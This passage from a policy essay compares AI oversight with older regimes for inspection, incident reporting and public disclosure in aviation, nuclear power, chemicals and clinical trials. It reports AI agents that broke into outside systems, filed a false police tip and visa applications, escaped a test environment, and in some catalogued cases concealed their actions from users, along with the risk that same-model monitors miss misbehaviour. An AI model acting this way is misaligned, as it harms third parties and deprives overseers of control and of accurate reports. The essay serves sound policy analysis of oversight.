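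Critics quickly compared the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports these criticisms and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

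Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the assessors are credible and their work is valuable, but that the terms fall short of what Altman pledged. That seems right. An NRC inspector can walk up to any operator and ask a question, and the most useful answers often come from someone management would not have put on a list. Still, no law required OpenAI to let anyone in, and four months inside a training programme should reveal more than another round of tests before release.

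### Who pays, chooses, publishes and acts

The older regimes differ most in how much control the inspected firm has over the inspector:

| Regime | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays the inspector | Who can act on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | A judge, when the owner applies | The owner, per inspection | Customs, by refusing a licence |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Local federal officials, with Treasury approval | The Treasury | Customs, by refusing a licence |
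| Nuclear plants | NRC | NRC, from industry fees | NRC, up to closing the plant |
| Largest national banks | OCC | OCC, from bank fees | OCC, by orders and fines |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing | FAA, by refusing a certificate |
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | State regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A common pool | State regulator |

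METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. Refusing payment lowers F in the auditor's inequality but does not remove it, because an evaluator also needs to be invited back. Goodfire has closer commercial ties. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, and he cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A levy on developers, paid into a pool managed by a third party, would work like the NRC's fees.

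According to Mother Jones, OpenAI picked its four assessors and in many cases can also approve the individual members of their teams. Illinois's SB 315 similarly requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Gujarat's factories also hired their own auditors. Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than for factory pollution, because only a few organisations have the skills and some specialise in one kind of test. Rechecking the auditors' work is easier to copy. A second team, possibly from a government body such as CAISI, could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on the same checkpoints.

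**Who may publish.** The terms for publishing findings have varied a good deal within a single year. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo's terms are better. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

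Publication matters more for AI assessments than for bank examinations, because bank examiners can force a bank to respond even when their findings stay secret, while an AI assessor has little influence except through the people who read its report. A government could require developers to give it the full report, including the redacted parts, and let the developer and assessor decide what to publish.

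Embedded assessors can warn OpenAI, but they cannot stop a training run or make the company fix anything. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards after the summer pilot, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company put one senior employee in charge of responding, publish a plan and send unresolved problems to its board. They would bring in a government body later, for serious problems these steps had not solved.

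Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had 31 findings and legal powers to act, but no deadline for using those powers. That is a reason for an AI law to set one. For instance, the law could give a developer 30 days to fix a serious flaw in its monitoring, after which the assessor would retest it. If the flaw was still there, the developer would have to suspend internal use of the affected agents. A government official would need the authority to order the suspension, and enough technical staff to judge whether the assessor was right.

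## Reporting accidents and near misses

Inspectors and assessors can watch only part of what a company does, so governments also depend on the people involved in a failure to report it. Mandatory systems require operators to report defined events, such as plane crashes, to a named authority by a deadline. Voluntary systems invite people to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, likewise separates formal incident reports to a government body from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge.

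Most safety systems need reports of both accidents and near misses. Accidents are few and hard to hide, so a government can define them in advance and punish operators who fail to report them. Near misses are far more common and can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone. But often only the people who made the mistake know about a near miss, and the threat of punishment gives them another reason not to report it.

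### How a plane crash led to a reporting system at NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 was heading for Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was about 44 miles away. The crew took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only closer to the runway. The controllers assumed the pilots would stay clear of the hills on their own. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

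Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had recently begun encouraging its pilots to report such events. It warned its other crews, but no system existed for passing the warning to TWA.

The FAA started a national reporting scheme in May 1975 and promised to waive most penalties for people who used it. Many pilots distrusted the offer because the FAA also wrote the rules and could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which understood aviation but had no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

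The FAA already had some evidence that immunity encouraged reporting. In 1968 it promised not to punish anyone who reported a near collision in the air, and it received more than 2,000 reports that year. Reports fell sharply after it withdrew the promise a few years later.

### What happens to a pilot's report

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and descends below her assigned altitude. Nobody is hurt, and she decides to tell NASA.

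1. **Filing.** She describes the event on a form and puts her name and telephone number on a separate strip. To qualify for immunity she must file within ten days of the event, or of the day she learned or should have learned about it.
2. **Screening.** At least two analysts read the report within three working days. Most are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, and they look first for hazards that need urgent attention.
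3. **Follow-up.** An analyst may telephone her to ask what she heard or what was distracting her.
4. **Removal of names.** NASA sends back the strip with a date stamp, which serves as her receipt, and keeps no copy. It also removes details that could identify her or her airline.
5. **Alert.** If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an anonymous alert to the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA cannot order them to act.
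6. **Publication.** Many of the anonymous reports go into a public database, which researchers can search.

The immunity is limited. If the FAA learns about the descent from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. She loses this protection if she acted deliberately, if the event shows that she is not competent to fly, or if the FAA has found her in violation within the past five years. The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

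A pilot who cares only about her own interests will file when

p × S > R

where p is the chance that the FAA finds out some other way, S is the penalty that the report would spare her, and R is the effort of filling in the form. R is a few minutes' work, so even a small p is enough. An AI company that reports an incident faces a different calculation, since the report itself may bring the lawsuit or the investigation.

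The offer also affects which events pilots report. They have more reason to report breaking a rule when radar might have recorded it than to report a hazard nobody would blame them for. NASA warns researchers not to estimate how common a problem is from the number of reports about it.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), handles accidents. It began in 1967 inside the Transportation Department, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975. Aircraft operators must notify it immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, including in-flight fires and flight-control failures. The board can demand evidence, and it determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. The transportation secretary has 90 days to answer a recommendation addressed to the department.

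The TWA crash shows why the investigator should not also be the regulator. If the FAA had investigated, it would have had to judge itself. Board members split three to two over how much to blame the crew, but they also named the FAA's conduct as a contributing factor, because the agency had known for years that pilots and controllers understood approach clearances differently.

Airlines and manufacturers take part in NTSB investigations because they know the aircraft best, but they are not allowed to send lawyers or insurers. Courts cannot admit the board's accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Litigants can still present the underlying facts in court.

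AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, which can keep investigating without an airline's consent. According to Anthropic, METR's review of the company's break-ins depends on an agreement that initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both consent. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

### Event reports from nuclear plants

The nuclear industry also missed a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and they soon closed off the leak, so the mistake did no harm. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in a memo that the same error at full power could uncover the core. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, where much the same sequence of events melted part of the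 core in March 1979.

Unlike United's near miss, the Davis-Besse event was reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, but nobody there was systematically comparing reports from different plants. After Three Mile Island, the commission created an office to do that and, in 1983, rewrote its reporting rules.

A plant must now telephone the commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of various lesser events. For many events it must also file a written report within 60 days, covering what happened, the cause, the possible consequences, the plant's corrective action and any similar past events there. The prompt call helps officials respond to an emergency, and the 60 days give engineers time to find out why it happened. The written reports are normally public.

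The commission also estimates how close each serious event came to disaster. Its analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too. Suppose an event disables one cooling system, and only two backups stand between the reactor and core damage. If they fail independently with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, the chance of core damage is

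0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. The commission calls an event a precursor if this figure is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor from one in a thousand. It put the corroded lid of 2002 at about 6 in 1,000.

This method lets officials pick out a few dangerous near misses from many harmless ones. AI developers will need something similar, because a company running thousands of agents could record many blocked or mistaken actions every day. But nobody has reliable failure rates for AI safeguards, and they may not fail independently. If an agent is monitored by a copy of the same model, a flaw that makes the agent misbehave could also make the monitor miss the misbehavior.

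### Why counts mislead

In some fields, even mandatory reporting systems miss most events. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how often harmful drug reactions are reported to official systems, and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. American doctors, unlike drug companies, generally don't have to report the reactions they see. GAO found in 1986 that less than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices.

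Because so many events go unreported, a rising count may be good news. Suppose AI companies have 100 incidents in one year and report 20% of them, then have 60 incidents the next year and report 60%:

| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 60% | 36 |

Reports rise by 80% while incidents fall by 40%. A minister who sees only the number of reports would conclude that AI had become more dangerous, and might punish the companies for reporting a larger share of their incidents.

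Officials can correct the count if they have a second source. Suppose researchers find 20 of the second year's incidents without using the companies' reports, and 12 of them are also among the 36 reports. That suggests the companies report about 60% of incidents, which gives a total of 36 / 0.6 = 60. The estimate assumes that the two sources find incidents independently. If both mostly catch the conspicuous ones, the true total is higher.

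Drug regulators often compare proportions of reports rather than counts. If 4% of the reports about one drug involve liver damage, compared with 1% for other drugs, the difference deserves investigation even if doctors report only a small fraction of all reactions. An AI agency could likewise check whether an unusually high share of the reports about one developer's models involve evasion of monitoring.

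### Who must report AI incidents, and how fast

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
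- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

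New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that defined reportable incidents more broadly than California's law does. It would have covered some events that only showed an increased risk of serious harm. Amendments then brought the definition close to California's, but with a shorter deadline for reporting.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, specifies how many days they have, depending on the harm. It also calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

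| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | To whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Same law, urgent cases | Frontier developers | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
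| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after learning of it, or of facts that support a reasonable belief |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
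| | | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Same | 5 days |
| | | Death | Same | 10 days |
| | | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days |
| CIRCIA (not in effect) | Covered organisations in 16 sectors | Substantial cyber incident | CISA | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Super Intelligence Force demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Affected parties and the government | Immediately |

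The EU periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is a warning to anyone drafting an AI equivalent that reporting can be delayed for years after a law passes. Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, but organisations still have no duty to report under it because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has not issued the final rule. CISA missed its legal deadline in October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). It also missed a September target and sent the rule to the White House budget office on 1 October. The rule was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears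 Completion* (2026).

Much of the delay comes from the number of organisations the proposed CIRCIA rule would cover, which CISA estimated at about 316,000, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Many objected to the cost and to overlap with other reporting duties. An AI rule should be easier to finish because it would cover only a handful of developers.

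Even after CIRCIA takes effect, it would also leave a gap, because it places the duty to report on the organisation whose systems are attacked. If an AI agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report the breach, but the agent's developer would not have to report that its agent had caused it.

### Testing the deadlines on the incidents of 2026

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is the best documented case. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was taking a test that used randomly selected websites when it came across a police form about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in to accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not explicitly banned it from submitting forms.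 The tip went to a spam folder, and no investigator followed it up.

The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police 9 days after that, on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Counting from discovery, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline and missed New York's 72-hour deadline by six days. Neither deadline applied, since nobody was hurt and the tip showed no catastrophic risk. A one-hour deadline from discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only 9 days.

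Anthropic discovered the visa applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. A department official said that a model had filed 19 of them in August and one in May (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). PJ Media, a conservative outlet, dates the August filings to 2025, but MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, puts all 20 between May and August 2026. Depending on which is right, Anthropic took either weeks or more than a year to discover most of them.

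A third case took about seven months to discover. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in the summer and found three other break-ins, but the scan missed a batch. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), the company came across that batch in August while preparing material for METR.

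In all three cases, most of the delay came before the incident was discovered. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it the same day, but an AI company may have to search its logs to learn what its agents did. A deadline that starts at discovery favours careless companies over those that search hard, since a careless company may never find anything to report. An AI law could fix this by requiring developers to review the transcripts of agents with internet access within, say, 30 days, and to keep a record of each review. Officials could then penalise a company that had not done the reviews.

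One company's disclosure can also prompt another to look for similar incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic described the first three break-ins from its own review and encouraged other developers to do the same. A mandatory report to a government office might not have had this effect if officials had kept it secret.

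OpenAI had little opportunity to stay silent about the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI went public a day later. Hugging Face's disclosure had made p, the chance that the failure would come out anyway, very high. Often there is no victim to disclose a failure. AI firms often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months afterwards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

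OpenAI was also late in notifying Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The state laws would not have helped, because a developer can comply with them by reporting on time to officials in California and New York, without telling the foreign agency whose website its model entered. An AI reporting law should therefore also set a deadline for notifying whoever was affected.

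### A demand with no stated penalty

The Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosures on 9 October. It told AI companies to immediately notify anyone affected by an incident, repair the damage and prevent a recurrence. It also expected them to compensate those affected and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24. The statement set no penalty and did not define "incident", so a developer could not tell whether one mistaken form would count as one.

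The demand has no obvious legal force either. The task force, which CNA describes as a group of advisers, has issued no regulation. But its members have powers of their own. Andrew Ferguson, one of its leaders, chairs the FTC, which can investigate companies and take them to court.

Anthropic had reported incidents that it believed had minimal real-world impact. The White House statement described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Other companies will have noticed this response. If reporting an incident brings an accusation of fraud and there is no known penalty for not reporting, the demand may lead companies to report fewer minor incidents, which are the easiest to keep to themselves.

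By November the task force was trying incentives. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. CNA's account of the meeting fits Geller's version better because it mentions protection for critical infrastructure providers.

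Relief for victims may bring in more reports of attacks, but it doesn't encourage the developer of the model involved to report. Relief for developers would be closer to what pilots get, though a blanket limit on liability is much broader than the FAA's offer. Pilots must file within ten days, and the offer excludes deliberate violations and accidents. An AI version could reduce a regulator's fine for a company that promptly reports an unintended event, while leaving injured people free to sue.

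Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of the reporting system, said in November that he was making progress on national standards. After meeting the Accord's signatories in December, the White House announced dates for auditors, boards and internal controls. CNA lists no date for incident reporting.

### Near misses that the definitions leave out

Under California's definition, a developer whose frontier model weights are stolen has no duty to report the theft unless someone is hurt or another category applies. Many break-ins by AI agents are also exempt, which helps explain why state officials did not count the Hugging Face attack. Only the clause on deception covers events before anyone is harmed, and the developer must judge for itself whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

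Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. But a law that requires reports only after injuries will produce very little evidence until someone is hurt. Ziosi adds that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The European code covers theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. But its deadlines apply to serious incidents, so an attempted theft that almost succeeded would not trigger a report. Near misses matter only as background to a serious incident, when a developer has seen a pattern of them that may be connected to it. CIRCIA is similarly narrow. Its proposed definition covers events that "actually" jeopardise a system or its information, whereas NIST's ordinary definition of a cybersecurity incident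 also includes events that imminently jeopardise them.

The broadest definition is in October's voluntary federal guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It covers both control incidents and control near-misses, which it defines as events that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. The false police tip probably qualifies as a control incident, even though Anthropic had not expressly banned the use of forms, because the definition covers implicit as well as explicit limits on a task. But a company could argue that one tip in a spam folder was not "significant", and the guidance leaves severity scores for future work.

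The guidance also excludes actions that an outsider caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent reads. That exclusion makes sense for studying how models behave on their own, but a government that wants to prevent harm also needs to know when an outsider nearly turned an agent against its operator. The system Michael is designing would fill part of this gap, since Stan reports that it should cover hacks and jailbreaks.

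METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, gives some idea of what the state laws miss. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no cases in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. Most of the 44 would probably not count as critical safety incidents, but an increase in cases like those 5 would be worth knowing about long before an agent caused serious harm. The total is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, because METR can list only the cases it hears about.

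Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins found two recurring problems: the model tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic says it had already described weaker forms of both in documents published with earlier models. These early signs resemble United's near miss in 1974, except that they were public. As at Davis-Besse in 1977, someone still had to recognise how serious they could become.

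A workable AI scheme could require prompt reports of control incidents and let engineers report near misses separately and anonymously. Hoefer notes that GovAI recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage candour. The FAA's approach of sparing the licences of people who report would not transfer directly, because AI engineers have no government licence to lose. Many would worry more about their employer than the government, so the scheme would have to protect them from dismissal.

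Who receives the reports also matters. The October guidance provides channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, and CISA will gain subpoena power under CIRCIA. NIST writes standards and does not punish companies, so it is the closest of the three to NASA's position in 1976. Sending near-miss reports to the task force, whose leaders include the head of the FTC, would recreate the problem that made pilots distrust the FAA.

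## Disclosure to the public

Officials who receive a report may lack the staff or authority to act on it. Some laws avoid this problem by requiring firms to publish the information. Investors may then sell their shares, neighbours may complain, journalists may write about the worst performers, and firms may not want to rank below their rivals. A firm that fears these reactions may change its behaviour without being ordered to.

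### Bhopal and the Toxics Release Inventory

On the night of 2 December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed several thousand people. The following August, a leak at another of the company's plants, in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Americans living near chemical plants wanted to know what was inside them, and in October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. According to a history on the environmental site MapCruzin, the Act's right-to-know provisions survived heavy opposition from industry and the Reagan administration's EPA.

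Much of the act concerns accidents like Bhopal, but its best-known part, the Toxics Release Inventory, covers the chemicals that plants release in ordinary operation. A plant has to report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and handles enough of a listed chemical in a year, regardless of how much it releases. The usual threshold is 25,000 pounds for a chemical the plant makes or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in some other way, such as for cleaning.

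By 1 July each year, the plant files a separate form for each chemical, stating how many pounds it released into the air, water and ground in the previous year, and how many it sent elsewhere. It can use estimates, because the act does not require new measurements. The EPA then publishes the figures for every plant. The inventory covers more than 21,000 facilities, according to ProPublica. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Logomasini 2010), a critique from a free-market think tank, cites cost estimates of up to nearly a billion dollars a year.

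The figures affected some companies before the public saw them. In June 1988, as the first forms came due, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. Many companies had never added up what their plants released, so their own managers were among the first to learn from the inventory.

### Did the releases really fall?

Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 45%. Supporters of disclosure often credit the inventory with this decline.

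The best-known evidence that investors cared comes from Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, a study of the first public release of the data in 1989. Hamilton looked for *abnormal returns*, the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

Here R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, and a and b describe how the share usually moves with the market. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in value on the day the figures came out. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher releases.

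A loss of $4.1 million is only 0.2% of a company worth $2 billion, so the average investor did not react very strongly. But Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most then cut their releases more than others in their industries. Investor pressure may explain this, although heavy polluters may also have had the cheapest reductions left to make. The reaction also depends on the industry. According to *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance*, investors in electric utilities rewarded decreases but did not punish increases, while investors in chemical companies did the opposite.

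Researchers disagree about whether the inventory data influenced neighbours. Earlier studies found that the data did not change households' behaviour, but Sanders, an economist who studied house prices, found that new data led people to revise their view of how polluted their area was.

There are several reasons to doubt that releases fell by as much as the reports suggest. One is that plants only have to report a chemical if they use more than a threshold amount of it. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent and releases 3,000 pounds of it. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and its releases fall in proportion, it no longer has to report, so its reported releases fall to zero even though it still releases about 2,860 pounds. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used data from Massachusetts, which also collects figures on how much of each chemical plants use, to estimate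 that this effect could explain as much as 40% of the reported decline there. If the same were true nationally, which nobody has shown, a 45% decline would shrink to 27%.

The EPA can lower a reporting threshold so that more plants must report. In 2001 it cut the threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100, according to a comment from the Mercatus Center. It can also loosen thresholds, as it did in 2006 when it let more plants use a short form that gives no quantities. The Environmental Working Group's *Stolen Inventory*, a campaign report, calculated that this change would hide almost 600,000 pounds of chemicals a year in California alone. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

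Plants also fill in the forms themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the air. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many natural sets of numbers the chance that the first digit is d follows Benford's law:

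P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers should start with 1 and under 5% with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some plants guessed or invented their figures. A later digit test of the inventory found no sign of widespread manipulation, but if every plant had reported exactly half of what it released, the digits would still have followed Benford's law.

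Simple mistakes can also go uncorrected for years. Journalists at ProPublica found what looked like dangerous emissions in the inventory that had caused no public outcry, then learned that the figures were wrong. The EPA does look for errors, and its *TRI Data Quality* lists warning signs such as a large change in releases or identical quantities year after year. In Colorado, a 2021 bill would have applied only to plants whose reported emissions exceeded certain thresholds, and some large emitters revised the figures they had already given the EPA. Campaigners then said they would remove the thresholds from the bill, according to The Colorado Sun (2021).

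Even the real part of the decline may have had other causes. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui found signs that petroleum refineries cut some of their toxic releases as a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Releases probably did fall, though by less than the forms suggest, and publication probably caused some of the decline. It is clearer that the inventory gave the public facts about individual plants that had been very hard to obtain before.

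### Clinical trials

A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes the two best can make a useless drug look effective. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* describes how SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

An American law of 2007 tries to prevent this by requiring sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must state in advance which outcomes they will measure. They must post the results, including side effects, in standard tables within a year of the last patient's final check on the main outcome. The law exempts the earliest safety trials, and sponsors can ask for a delay if the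 product is not yet on the market.

This design fixes a weakness of the weather modification register, where nobody can easily tell that a report is missing. A registered trial has a completion date, so anyone can work out when its results are due. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, wrote software to do this for the whole website. They found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019:

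- 1,722 of them (40.9%) had reported within the year allowed;
- 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all, including late;
- only 31.4% of those sponsored by the US government had reported on time.

Companies were considerably more likely to comply than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials on the site were more likely to comply than those with few. The companies may have had staff whose job was to file the results. DeVito and colleagues blamed noncompliance on a lack of enforcement. They estimated that the FDA, which could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, could have collected over $4 billion by then, but they found no record of any fines.

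The share of trials with results had since risen to 77.4% of 20,855 trials by February 2024, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen. The FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials most likely to be covered had no results. Both figures count late reports as results, so neither measures how many sponsors met the deadline.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It had seldom contacted sponsors before then. It issued 58 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2021, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, and the total had reached 232 by April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. If a sponsor ignores a preliminary notice, the FDA can send a formal notice of noncompliance and then impose a fine. In July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*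 enforcement page listed eight formal notices and no fines. It listed response letters for six of the eight, so formal notices do seem to get attention. The agency sent two more formal notices in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

DeVito's group keeps a public list of overdue trials by sponsor. The list puts some pressure on universities and companies that care about their reputations, but it has not replaced enforcement. DeVito welcomed this year's reminders and thinks that telling people they are late might be enough to increase reporting.

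### Why some disclosure works

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure policies on subjects ranging from food labels to terrorism alerts. They call these policies *targeted transparency*, meaning rules that make organisations publish specific, comparable facts in order to reduce a particular risk or improve a service. In their account, a policy works only if it completes a cycle:

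1. People notice the information and understand it.
2. They act differently because of it.
3. The organisation notices that they have acted differently, and why.
4. It improves the thing that the information describes.

They add that people are most likely to use information that reaches them when and where they already make a decision. Their favourite example is the letter grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed in their windows since 1998. Diners can see a C and eat elsewhere, and the owner can see that customers are staying away. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene scores rose after the grades appeared and that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. A later reanalysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues weakened the example by attributing the drop in illness to the end of a salmonella outbreak.

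The United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert in 2002. Most people understood that orange was worse than yellow, but they did not know what to do differently on an orange day. The government dropped the system in 2011.

The chemical inventory falls between these two. A family cannot easily move away from a factory, and total pounds are a poor measure of danger, because a pound of mercury is far more harmful than a pound of methanol. Journalists and campaigners did much to make the data usable by ranking plants and explaining the numbers. The readers who matter for clinical trials are doctors and researchers who review all the evidence on a drug, and they can use the tables well if sponsors post them.

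### What AI developers have to publish

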